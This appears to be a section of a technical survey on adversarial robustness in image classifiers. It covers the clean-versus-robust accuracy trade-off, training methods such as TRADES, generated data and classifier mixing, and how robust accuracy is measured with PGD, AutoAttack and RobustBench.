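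Recent work on natural images also finds that robust models and people draw class boundaries in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, but their average had to be near 50% because exactly one model in each pair matched any given answer. The results for 17 other robust models are more informative. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. The pictures lie outside the perturbation budgets, so the mismatch does not contradict the models'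 robustness scores.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of a class. The dimension was lower for more robust networks, but even for the best it remained far above that of the photographs. The comparison is uneven because people also recognise a cat under faint noise, and the set of photographs excludes such pictures. Still, the networks confidently classify images that look like noise to people, so robustness to small perturbations does not ensure that a model's classifications depend on what an image shows.

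### Choosing a budget

A larger budget makes invalid images more likely and reduces clean accuracy more. Two studies of fast adversarial training, which uses an attack that needs less computation during training, report results on CIFAR-10 for several budgets. *SORA* (2026) measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used AutoAttack. Both studies appear to use the same budget for the test attack as for training.

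| Budget | Clean accuracy, *SORA* | Robust accuracy (PGD), *SORA* | Clean accuracy, *Catastrophic Overfitting* | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack), *Catastrophic Overfitting* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | – | – | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 87.85% | 66.86% | 85.71% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 79.90% | 48.64% | 79.81% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 72.18% | 37.32% | – | – |
| 16/255 | 67.66% | 27.12% | – | – |

Raising the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 6 to 8 points. The higher limit is worthwhile only if an attacker could realistically make changes of that size and people would still give the changed image its original label.

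To test whether a perturbation changes what people see in an image, researchers have to show them attacked images, not images with random noise. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, whereas random noise of that size doesn't depict anything. The attack should target a robust model, because Bartoldson and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that attacks on robust models fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks.

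A small study is enough for a basic check that people can still recognise what perturbed images show. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified images overlaid with geometric patterns, 25 at each level of difficulty, and scored above 93% at every level. A study of this size can detect a badly chosen attack, but it can't estimate a small share of invalid images. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a protocol for larger, statistically sound studies, but it tests whether people notice that an image has been modified. A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) likewise asked participants whether bird photographs had been perturbed, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. People can notice noise in a photograph and still recognise the bird, so these tests don't measure whether a perturbation has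 changed the class.

The right budget also depends on the images and the classes. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker can concentrate the change on a small object and replace it. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph into a pineapple with a change of ℓ2 size 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Small objects and closely related classes therefore need separate checks, because an average over the whole dataset can hide these cases. It also helps to include some images whose true class has changed, to test whether the model's prediction changes too. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps or harms when a large change should alter the label.

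No later benchmark appears to have adopted the filtering that Bartoldson and colleagues proposed, and the RobustBench scores that Bunzel compared in 2026 still count every changed answer as an error. The closest follow-up is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, given a few classes to choose from, picked the attacker's target label for images perturbed within 8/255. It calls for a test of whether a perturbation has changed what people see in the image. Until such a test is standard, an evaluator who filters out images should report robust accuracy with and without those images, and have people rate the model's correct answers as well as its failures.

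## Training methods that reduce the cost or set the balance

Each training run produces a model with a particular clean accuracy and robust accuracy, which together are its operating point. Some training methods let the trainer exchange one accuracy for the other, while others raise at least one without lowering either. It is often impossible to tell which kind a method is from a single run. For example, if a new method gains two points of robust accuracy and loses one point of clean accuracy, an older method might have achieved the same result with a different setting.

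### The TRADES loss and its weight

The best-known method for setting the balance is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from the identity that robust error is standard error plus boundary error. With two labels, the model outputs a score *f*(*x*) whose sign is its answer, and *y* is +1 or −1. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

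Here φ is a loss that falls as its argument grows and is at least 1 when the argument is zero or negative, such as the hinge loss max(1 − *a*, 0). The first term penalises wrong answers on unchanged images and stands in for the standard error, while the second stands in for the boundary error. If some allowed *x′* reverses the model's answer, the product *f*(*x*)*f*(*x′*) is zero or negative, so the second term is at least 1 for that image. The average of the second term over all images is therefore never smaller than the boundary error.

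The parameter λ sets the balance. When λ is very large, the argument of the second φ is close to zero for every image, so the term is nearly constant and has no influence on training. When λ is very small, the term penalises any reversal extremely heavily. In the example with alternating intervals, a very large λ leads to the classifier with no standard error, and a very small λ leads to the one that always answers +1.

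For more than two labels, *f*(*x*) becomes a list of class probabilities and *L* is usually cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big], \qquad \beta = 1/\lambda$$

The second term of the TRADES loss compares the predictions on the original and attacked images and does not use the correct label, whereas the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label. TRADES can therefore also use unlabelled images, as robust self-training does. The attack has to start from a slightly shifted image, because at the original image *x* the two predictions agree and the gradient is zero. The multi-class form is a heuristic extension, since the theorem behind the method covers only two labels.

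Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several weights, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
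| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raises robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

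The right weight also depends on the training data. With a million generated images added to CIFAR-10, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports 92.46% clean and 62.32% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at β = 2, 91.12% and 63.35% at β = 5, and 90.25% and 63.19% at β = 8. Raising β from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy by 0.87 points without improving robustness. That drop is larger than run-to-run variation, since five repeated runs at β = 5 varied by only 0.12 to 0.15 points (one standard deviation). A trainer who copied a high weight from an older recipe would therefore lose clean accuracy with no gain in robustness.

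### The training budget as a second control

The weight β determines how strongly training penalises changes in prediction within a fixed perturbation budget. The training budget ε is the maximum size of those perturbations. Reducing ε raises clean accuracy, as the budget sweeps on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 showed, but makes the model less robust to attacks that use the full test budget.

Training can also mix budgets. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws a budget at random for each example. With *N* non-zero budgets, it chooses an unchanged image with probability *M*/(*M* + *N*) and otherwise picks one of the *N* budgets with equal chance. Raising *M* from 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10 gave these accuracies:

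| Network | *M* | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.08% | 80.44% | 66.69% | 43.45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 92.77% | 80.58% | 66.83% | 44.85% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 94.19% | 82.62% | 69.40% | 48.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 94.56% | 82.32% | 68.87% | 46.63% |

Training on a larger share of unchanged images raised clean accuracy in both networks. It lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points in the larger network but improved robustness in the smaller one. The share of unchanged images is therefore a less predictable control than β, and the trainer has to check its effect at the perturbation budget that matters.

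### Generated training images

Extra data can improve both standard and robust accuracy. The largest single step came in 2023, when *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* took an existing TRADES recipe that trained on images from a diffusion model, substituted a better diffusion model, and changed little else. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise step by step. Each generated image's label is the class the generator was set to produce. For the million-image set, an ordinary classifier scored five million candidates, and the researchers kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. Real images made up 30% of each training batch, or 20% for the larger generated sets.

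A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The previous best model without outside data used the same architecture and 100 million images from an older generator, and scored 88.74% and 66.11%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 63.56% to 75.22% and robust accuracy from 34.64% to 42.67%.

A series of runs with a WideResNet-28-10 shows how the number of generated images matters on CIFAR-10:

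| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network lost 9 points of robust accuracy if training continued past its best epoch. With 500,000 or more generated images, this overfitting disappeared and longer training helped. Beyond a million images, the gains were small, which the researchers attribute to the network's limited capacity.

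The quality of the generated images also matters. When the generator took 5 steps per image instead of 20, the FID score, which measures distance from real images, rose from 1.82 to 35.54. The classifier's standard accuracy fell to 88.92% and its robust accuracy to 57.78%.

The CIFAR generators learned only from the classifier's own training images. They probably help because they capture how images vary between the training examples, which a classifier learns poorly from robust training on 50,000 images. Later records built on this approach, including the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached by scaling it up. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

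### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging is much cheaper. During training, the program keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights after each update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

After training, the averaged copy makes the predictions. With τ = 0.995, as in the recipe with generated images, it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations of individual updates, which tends to improve accuracy on new images.

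*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) collects results that give a rough estimate of the benefit of weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy with weight averaging, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% without it. The gain is mainly in robust accuracy, but the 3-point difference is not all due to averaging, because the two networks are slightly different versions of an 18-layer ResNet and the results come from different experiments.

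### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Instead of making one network do both jobs, a defender can combine two. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the class probabilities of an ordinary network *g* and a robust network *h*:

$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

An attacker can easily make *g* confident in a wrong label, so the mixture's robustness has to come from *h*. Suppose *h* prefers the correct class by a margin *m* over every other class. In the worst case, *g* gives probability 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the right one. The correct class still wins if α*m* is larger than 1 − α, or

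$$m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) proves essentially this condition, which must hold for every allowed perturbation. With α = 0.8, the robust network needs a margin of 0.25. With α below 0.5, the required margin exceeds 1, which is impossible, so the mixture has no guaranteed robustness.

The mixture can keep most of the ordinary network's clean accuracy because robust networks tend to have low confidence when they are wrong. For example, suppose the robust network wrongly gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40 on an unchanged picture of a dog, while the ordinary network gives "dog" 0.99. With α = 0.8, the mixture gives "dog" about 0.52 and "cat" at most 0.36. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.20 on an attacked picture of a cat, and the ordinary network gives "dog" 1.00, the mixture still gives "cat" the higher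 probability, 0.48 to 0.36. However, the mixture can misclassify an attacked image that the robust network gets right by a narrow margin.

Adaptive smoothing adds a third network, adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs, that sets α for each image. On CIFAR-100, it reached 85.21% clean accuracy, 10.0 points above the robust network it used, and 38.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.0 points below that network.

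*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does without the third network and further training. It makes the ordinary network give probability 1 to its preferred class, which does little harm under attack because that network is usually almost certain of its wrong answers anyway. It then widens the difference between the robust network's confident and unconfident predictions. To do this, it standardises the scores that the robust network computes before converting them to probabilities, shifts them by a constant *c*, pushes low values towards zero, raises the result to a power *p* and multiplies by *s*. Without the shift and the push towards zero, *p* = 2 and *s* = 1/4 would keep scores of 3 and 1 two units apart but shrink the gap between 1.2 and 1.0 from 0.2 to 0.11. A search over 512 combinations finds the settings that let the ordinary network correct the most mistakes while preserving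 a chosen share of the robust network's correct answers under attack, 98.5% in the CIFAR experiments.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 percentage points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. In relative terms, it cut standard error by 28.5% and raised robust error by 4.7% on CIFAR-10, and cut standard error by 12.1% and raised robust error by 2.6% on ImageNet. MixedNUTS can change the balance without retraining, whereas TRADES needs a new training run for each weight. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixtures of two TRADES-family networks, trained with weights of 0 and 6, also gave better trade-offs than single networks trained with weights in between.

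All these gains are in clean accuracy. They come partly from the ordinary network's extra training data, since Bai and colleagues chose ordinary models that had used it. Running two networks also takes more computation than running the robust network alone, though the increase can be as low as 25%.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse modifies a robust network after training and leaves its weights alone. For each channel (one of the parallel feature maps inside the network), it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. Just before each activation function, it then replaces values close to the mean:

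$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le k\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*MeanSparse* is based on the idea that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the class, yet an attacker can combine many small changes to them. One pass over the CIFAR-10 training set took under two minutes. On one CIFAR-10 network, *k* = 0.25 raised accuracy under a gradient attack from 73.87% to 74.74% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.24%. At *k* = 0.5, clean accuracy fell to 92.37% and accuracy under attack fell to 72.37%, below the original 73.87%.

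MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 record model under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%. On ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%, again with almost no change in clean accuracy. The method did not make ordinarily trained networks robust.

The 75.28% figure is less certain than the 73.71% it improves on, because gradient-based attacks get less guidance from the modified network. Its output doesn't change within the flattened range, so the gradient there is zero. *MeanSparse* acknowledges that this gradient masking can make a model look more robust than it is, but reports that attacks without gradients also did worse against the modified networks, and that attacks designed for MeanSparse removed only a little of the gain. On CIFAR-100, however, the stronger attack listed by RobustBench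 reduced the modified network's accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the unmodified network's 42.67% under AutoAttack. The unmodified network might also do worse under the stronger attack, so some of the gain may remain, but AutoAttack alone can't establish how much.

Other modules have to be trained with the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a module that is trained to scale down the internal signals that perturbations exploit. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 44.28% to 47.28% and lowered its clean accuracy from 85.04% to 84.37%. In the same comparison, an older module, FPCM, which adjusts low- and high-frequency features, raised robust accuracy to 46.14% and clean accuracy to 85.51%.

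### RPAT and Robust Alignment

Two recent methods change the training loss to reduce the trade-off. Wang and Liu base theirs on a measurement of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, whose scores changed less on images where an attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training made the model too insensitive to perturbations on the difficult images, which leaves the decision boundary in the wrong place. A simpler explanation is that an image near the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to cross it, so successful attacks would produce small changes in any case.

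Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), asks the scores to change evenly between the original image *x* and the attacked image *x′*. With *z* for the scores and *x_t* = *x* + *t*(*x′* − *x*) for a point in between, the loss is

$$L(x',y) + w\cdot\text{MSE}\left(\frac{z(x_t)-z(x)}{t},\ \frac{z(x')-z(x_t)}{1-t}\right)$$

where *L* is the usual loss on the attacked image, MSE is the mean squared difference, *w* is a weight and *t* is normally 1/2. If the score for "cat" falls from 4 to 1 under attack, a value of 2.5 at the midpoint adds no penalty, but 3.8 does, because nearly all of the change then happens in the second half. TRADES, in contrast, penalises the change itself.

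Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, focus on images near the decision boundary, which the model labels correctly but mislabels after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training perturbations for these images hardly affected robust accuracy and could improve clean accuracy, but doing so for all the other images badly damaged robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a small fixed perturbation for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or flipping, and attacks both. It trains the model to make its prediction on a blend of the two attacked copies match the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked copies.

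The table shows the change in clean accuracy, then in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for a ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives misclassified images more weight, and Consistency-AT trains the network to make similar predictions for attacked copies of the same image.

| Dataset | RPAT added to PGD training | RPAT added to TRADES | RPAT added to MART | RPAT added to Consistency-AT | RAAT compared with PGD training |
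|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.28, +1.26 | +0.35, −0.15 | −2.49, +0.33 | +0.70, +1.26 | +0.77, +1.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.66, −0.14 | +2.11, +0.54 | +0.89, +0.34 | +1.80, +0.92 | +1.97, +0.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +1.36, +0.70 | +2.02, +0.32 | +2.06, +0.61 | +3.20, +1.24 | +0.45, +0.81 |

RPAT raised both clean and robust accuracy in nine of the twelve cases. RAAT raised both on all three datasets with this network, reaching 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT gained 0.5 to 1.3 points of robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was flat on both CIFAR datasets. Results typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so the smallest changes could be noise. RAAT's lead over Consistency-AT on CIFAR-10, 0.27 points clean and 0.22 robust, is within that range. Much of RAAT's benefit may therefore come from the consistency requirement that the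 two methods share.

RPAT and RAAT also improve ReBAT, a stronger baseline that already includes weight averaging. With a WideResNet-34-10, ReBAT scores 85.25% clean and 54.78% robust accuracy. Adding RPAT raised these to 86.76% and 54.97%, a gain almost entirely in clean accuracy. On a smaller network, adding RAAT raised ReBAT's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and its robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. These improvements are modest compared with the 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 9.0 points of robust accuracy gained from a million generated images.

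*ExGrad* (October 2026) reported a larger gain from a change to training alone. Its method subtracts the gradient computed on clean images during adversarial training, with a strength *R*. In one setting, *R* = 0.8 beat adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, by 3.84 points of clean accuracy and 1.75 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In another, the robust gain was only 0.47 points. With a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10, raising *R* to 1.2 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD to 59.23% but lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, so tuning *R* with PGD alone would lead to a worse model.

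### Matching the method to the cause

If a network resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones, it needs more data or better use of the data it has. The best options are generated images or, where unlabelled photographs are available, robust self-training. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes such data as improving the best achievable trade-off between standard and robust error. Weight averaging takes so little computation that it is worth using regardless. Early stopping helps mainly when the dataset is small.

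When a network is not robust even on its training images, a larger network is the better remedy. With a million generated images and otherwise equal settings, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 91.98% and robust accuracy from 63.35% to 65.54%.

If perturbations change what an image shows, the training budget should be smaller, at least for the affected images. Changing the TRADES weight would only reduce the problem, because the second term would still penalise different predictions on the two sides of a real change of class. RAAT uses smaller perturbations for images near the model's decision boundary, which may include some of the affected images, but it does not check what people see in them.

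Where the data force a choice between accurate but fragile features and robust ones, no training method can remove the trade-off. The trainer can only choose the balance, with β or by mixing. The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved applies to both mixtures and single networks. Mixing can still show whether a particular network has reached such a limit. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained almost 8 points of clean accuracy and lost less than 1 point of robust accuracy. Unless the attacks missed many weaknesses, most of the loss of clean accuracy that mixing reversed was not required by the data.

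## Measuring robust error with standard attacks

Showing that a method improves the trade-off requires measuring robust error, and the measurement is only as reliable as the attack used. Robust error is easiest to measure for a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same image, with usable gradients, which let an attacker compute how each pixel affects that output. Defences that add randomness or clean the image before passing it to the model need attacks designed for them.

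### The procedure

1. Fix the threat model: the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. The test budget should be the one the defence was designed for, and even small differences need stating. RobustBench, for example, notes which of its CIFAR-10 entries use 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.
2. Choose the test images before seeing any results, and use the same ones for every model. Croce and Hein used the whole test set for the smaller datasets and 1,000 images for ImageNet.
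3. Attack every image that the model labels correctly. The others already count as errors.
4. Check that the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps, which should not make the attack succeed more often, and trying other step sizes.
5. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and all the attack settings. Plot the attack's success rate against the budget, and release the code and the trained model.

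An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image towards the robust error if any of them fools the model on it. If one attack fools the model on images 1 and 2 and another on images 2 and 3, the robust error includes all three. Averaging accuracy over attacks overstates robustness, because an attacker would use whichever attack works. A model that keeps 80% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another has a robust accuracy of at most 10%, although the average is 45%.

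### Steps and restarts

PGD usually takes steps of a fixed size. Large steps cross the allowed region quickly but overshoot the best points, while small ones may never reach them. Adding steps doesn't necessarily help, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off early unless the steps were extremely small, and the runs with such small steps ended no better.

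An attack with too few steps can hide a large loss of robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack at 8/255 and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255, robust accuracy instead rose to 86%. Someone who monitored training with the three-step attack would have concluded that both clean and robust accuracy were improving.

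A restart runs the attack again from another random point, and an image counts as an error if any run succeeds. Restarts can make up for a mediocre attack, but they require a lot of computation. For one CIFAR-10 model from 2019, the original evaluation used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, up to 36,000 steps per image, and measured 52.81% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 52.84% with far less computation.

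### The loss function

Cross-entropy can fail as an attack loss when the model is extremely confident, because its gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but it increases a 2-point lead for the correct label to 200 points, which leaves the other labels with probabilities of around 10⁻⁸⁷ or less. 32-bit arithmetic rounds these to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

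Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model trained with a method called neural level sets. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD barely reduced the model's accuracy. Dividing the scores by a constant, which again changes no answers, made the attack far more effective.

They designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities. With *z_y* for the correct label's score and *z*₍₁₎, *z*₍₂₎, *z*₍₃₎ for the scores in descending order,

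$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the top three scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first belongs to the correct label, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. The loss is positive only when a wrong label has the highest score.

The choice of loss affects the result more than the step size does. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the numerator of the DLR loss. The table shows mean robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

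| Loss | PGD, most effective fixed-step version | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the CW or DLR loss lowers the average by 4 to 6 points, while adjusting the step size lowers it by 1 or 2. CW and DLR are close on average, but on individual models CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

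### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that survived the previous ones. The settings are also fixed, so an evaluator can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. An image that survives all four attacks has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 gradient-free queries.

The first attack is APGD with cross-entropy, run for 100 steps. The first step is twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. The attack checks its progress after 22 steps and then at shorter and shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best point. Adjusting the step size avoids the failures caused by a badly chosen fixed step, but the attack can still fail because of cross-entropy.

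The second attack, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. That covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting several labels helps because an untargeted attack pushes the image towards whichever wrong label is currently strongest, and can get stuck when another would be easier to reach. On 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, the targeted version found lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one with five restarts. For one CIFAR-10 model, measured robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.

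Targeted FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct label and the target as flat and moves towards it. It uses the gradients of the scores, so it can succeed where the gradient of the loss has vanished.

The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks at the model's scores and keeps those changes that help. It is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it can still work against a model whose gradients are useless.

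Results for five CIFAR-10 models show how differently the attacks can fail. All figures are percentages. The figures under each attack are robust accuracy when that attack runs alone on the full test set.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
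| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

On the PGD-trained model, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result, which is typical of plain adversarial training. On the others, at least one attack misses most of the model's weaknesses. FAB finds no adversarial examples against *k*-winners-take-all, a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer, while Square Attack finds the most. Across all the deterministic models in the re-test, targeted APGD was the most dependable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. FAB fell as much as 59 points behind, Square Attack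 70 and APGD with cross-entropy 89.

### The re-test of published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Some papers had tested only a subset of the images, but that can't account for drops this large.

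The re-test also changed the apparent trade-off. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the two with the highest reported robust accuracies (68.7% and 66.9%) had clean accuracies of 90.25% and 92.82%. They seemed far more robust than the PGD-trained network and more accurate on clean images. Under AutoAttack, their robust accuracies fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, below the PGD-trained network's 44.04%, so they had kept their clean accuracy largely by being less robust.

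Most models that used ordinary adversarial training lost between 2 and 5 points. The best CIFAR-10 model in the re-test, at 59.53%, used adversarial training with extra unlabelled images.

### What RobustBench records and excludes

RobustBench grew out of this re-test. For each model, it lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest robust accuracy measured under any attack, the architecture, the publication and whether training used extra data. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, but the team may temporarily list a model without a copy and mark it as unverified.

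They exclude three kinds of model because standard attacks tend to fail on them whether or not they are robust:

- Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for instance because they round their inputs. Gradient-based attacks get no guidance from them.
- Models with randomness in their predictions. The same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
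- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, which makes their gradients very expensive or difficult to compute.

Croce and colleagues accept that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests become available. Because of the exclusions, a model's absence from RobustBench is not evidence of how robust it is.

When a stronger attack succeeds, the AutoAttack figure stays in the table, but the ranking follows the lower one. In the CIFAR-10 table as it stood in April 2026, 16 of the 98 defended models had a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score. For 12 of them the difference was less than 0.4 points. The other four had much larger drops:

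| Model | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

All four entries have an unusual component that can interfere with gradients. AutoAttack therefore seems accurate to within a fraction of a point for ordinary adversarially trained networks and unreliable for networks with such a component. But this evidence is one-sided, because many of the other entries may never have been tested with a stronger attack.

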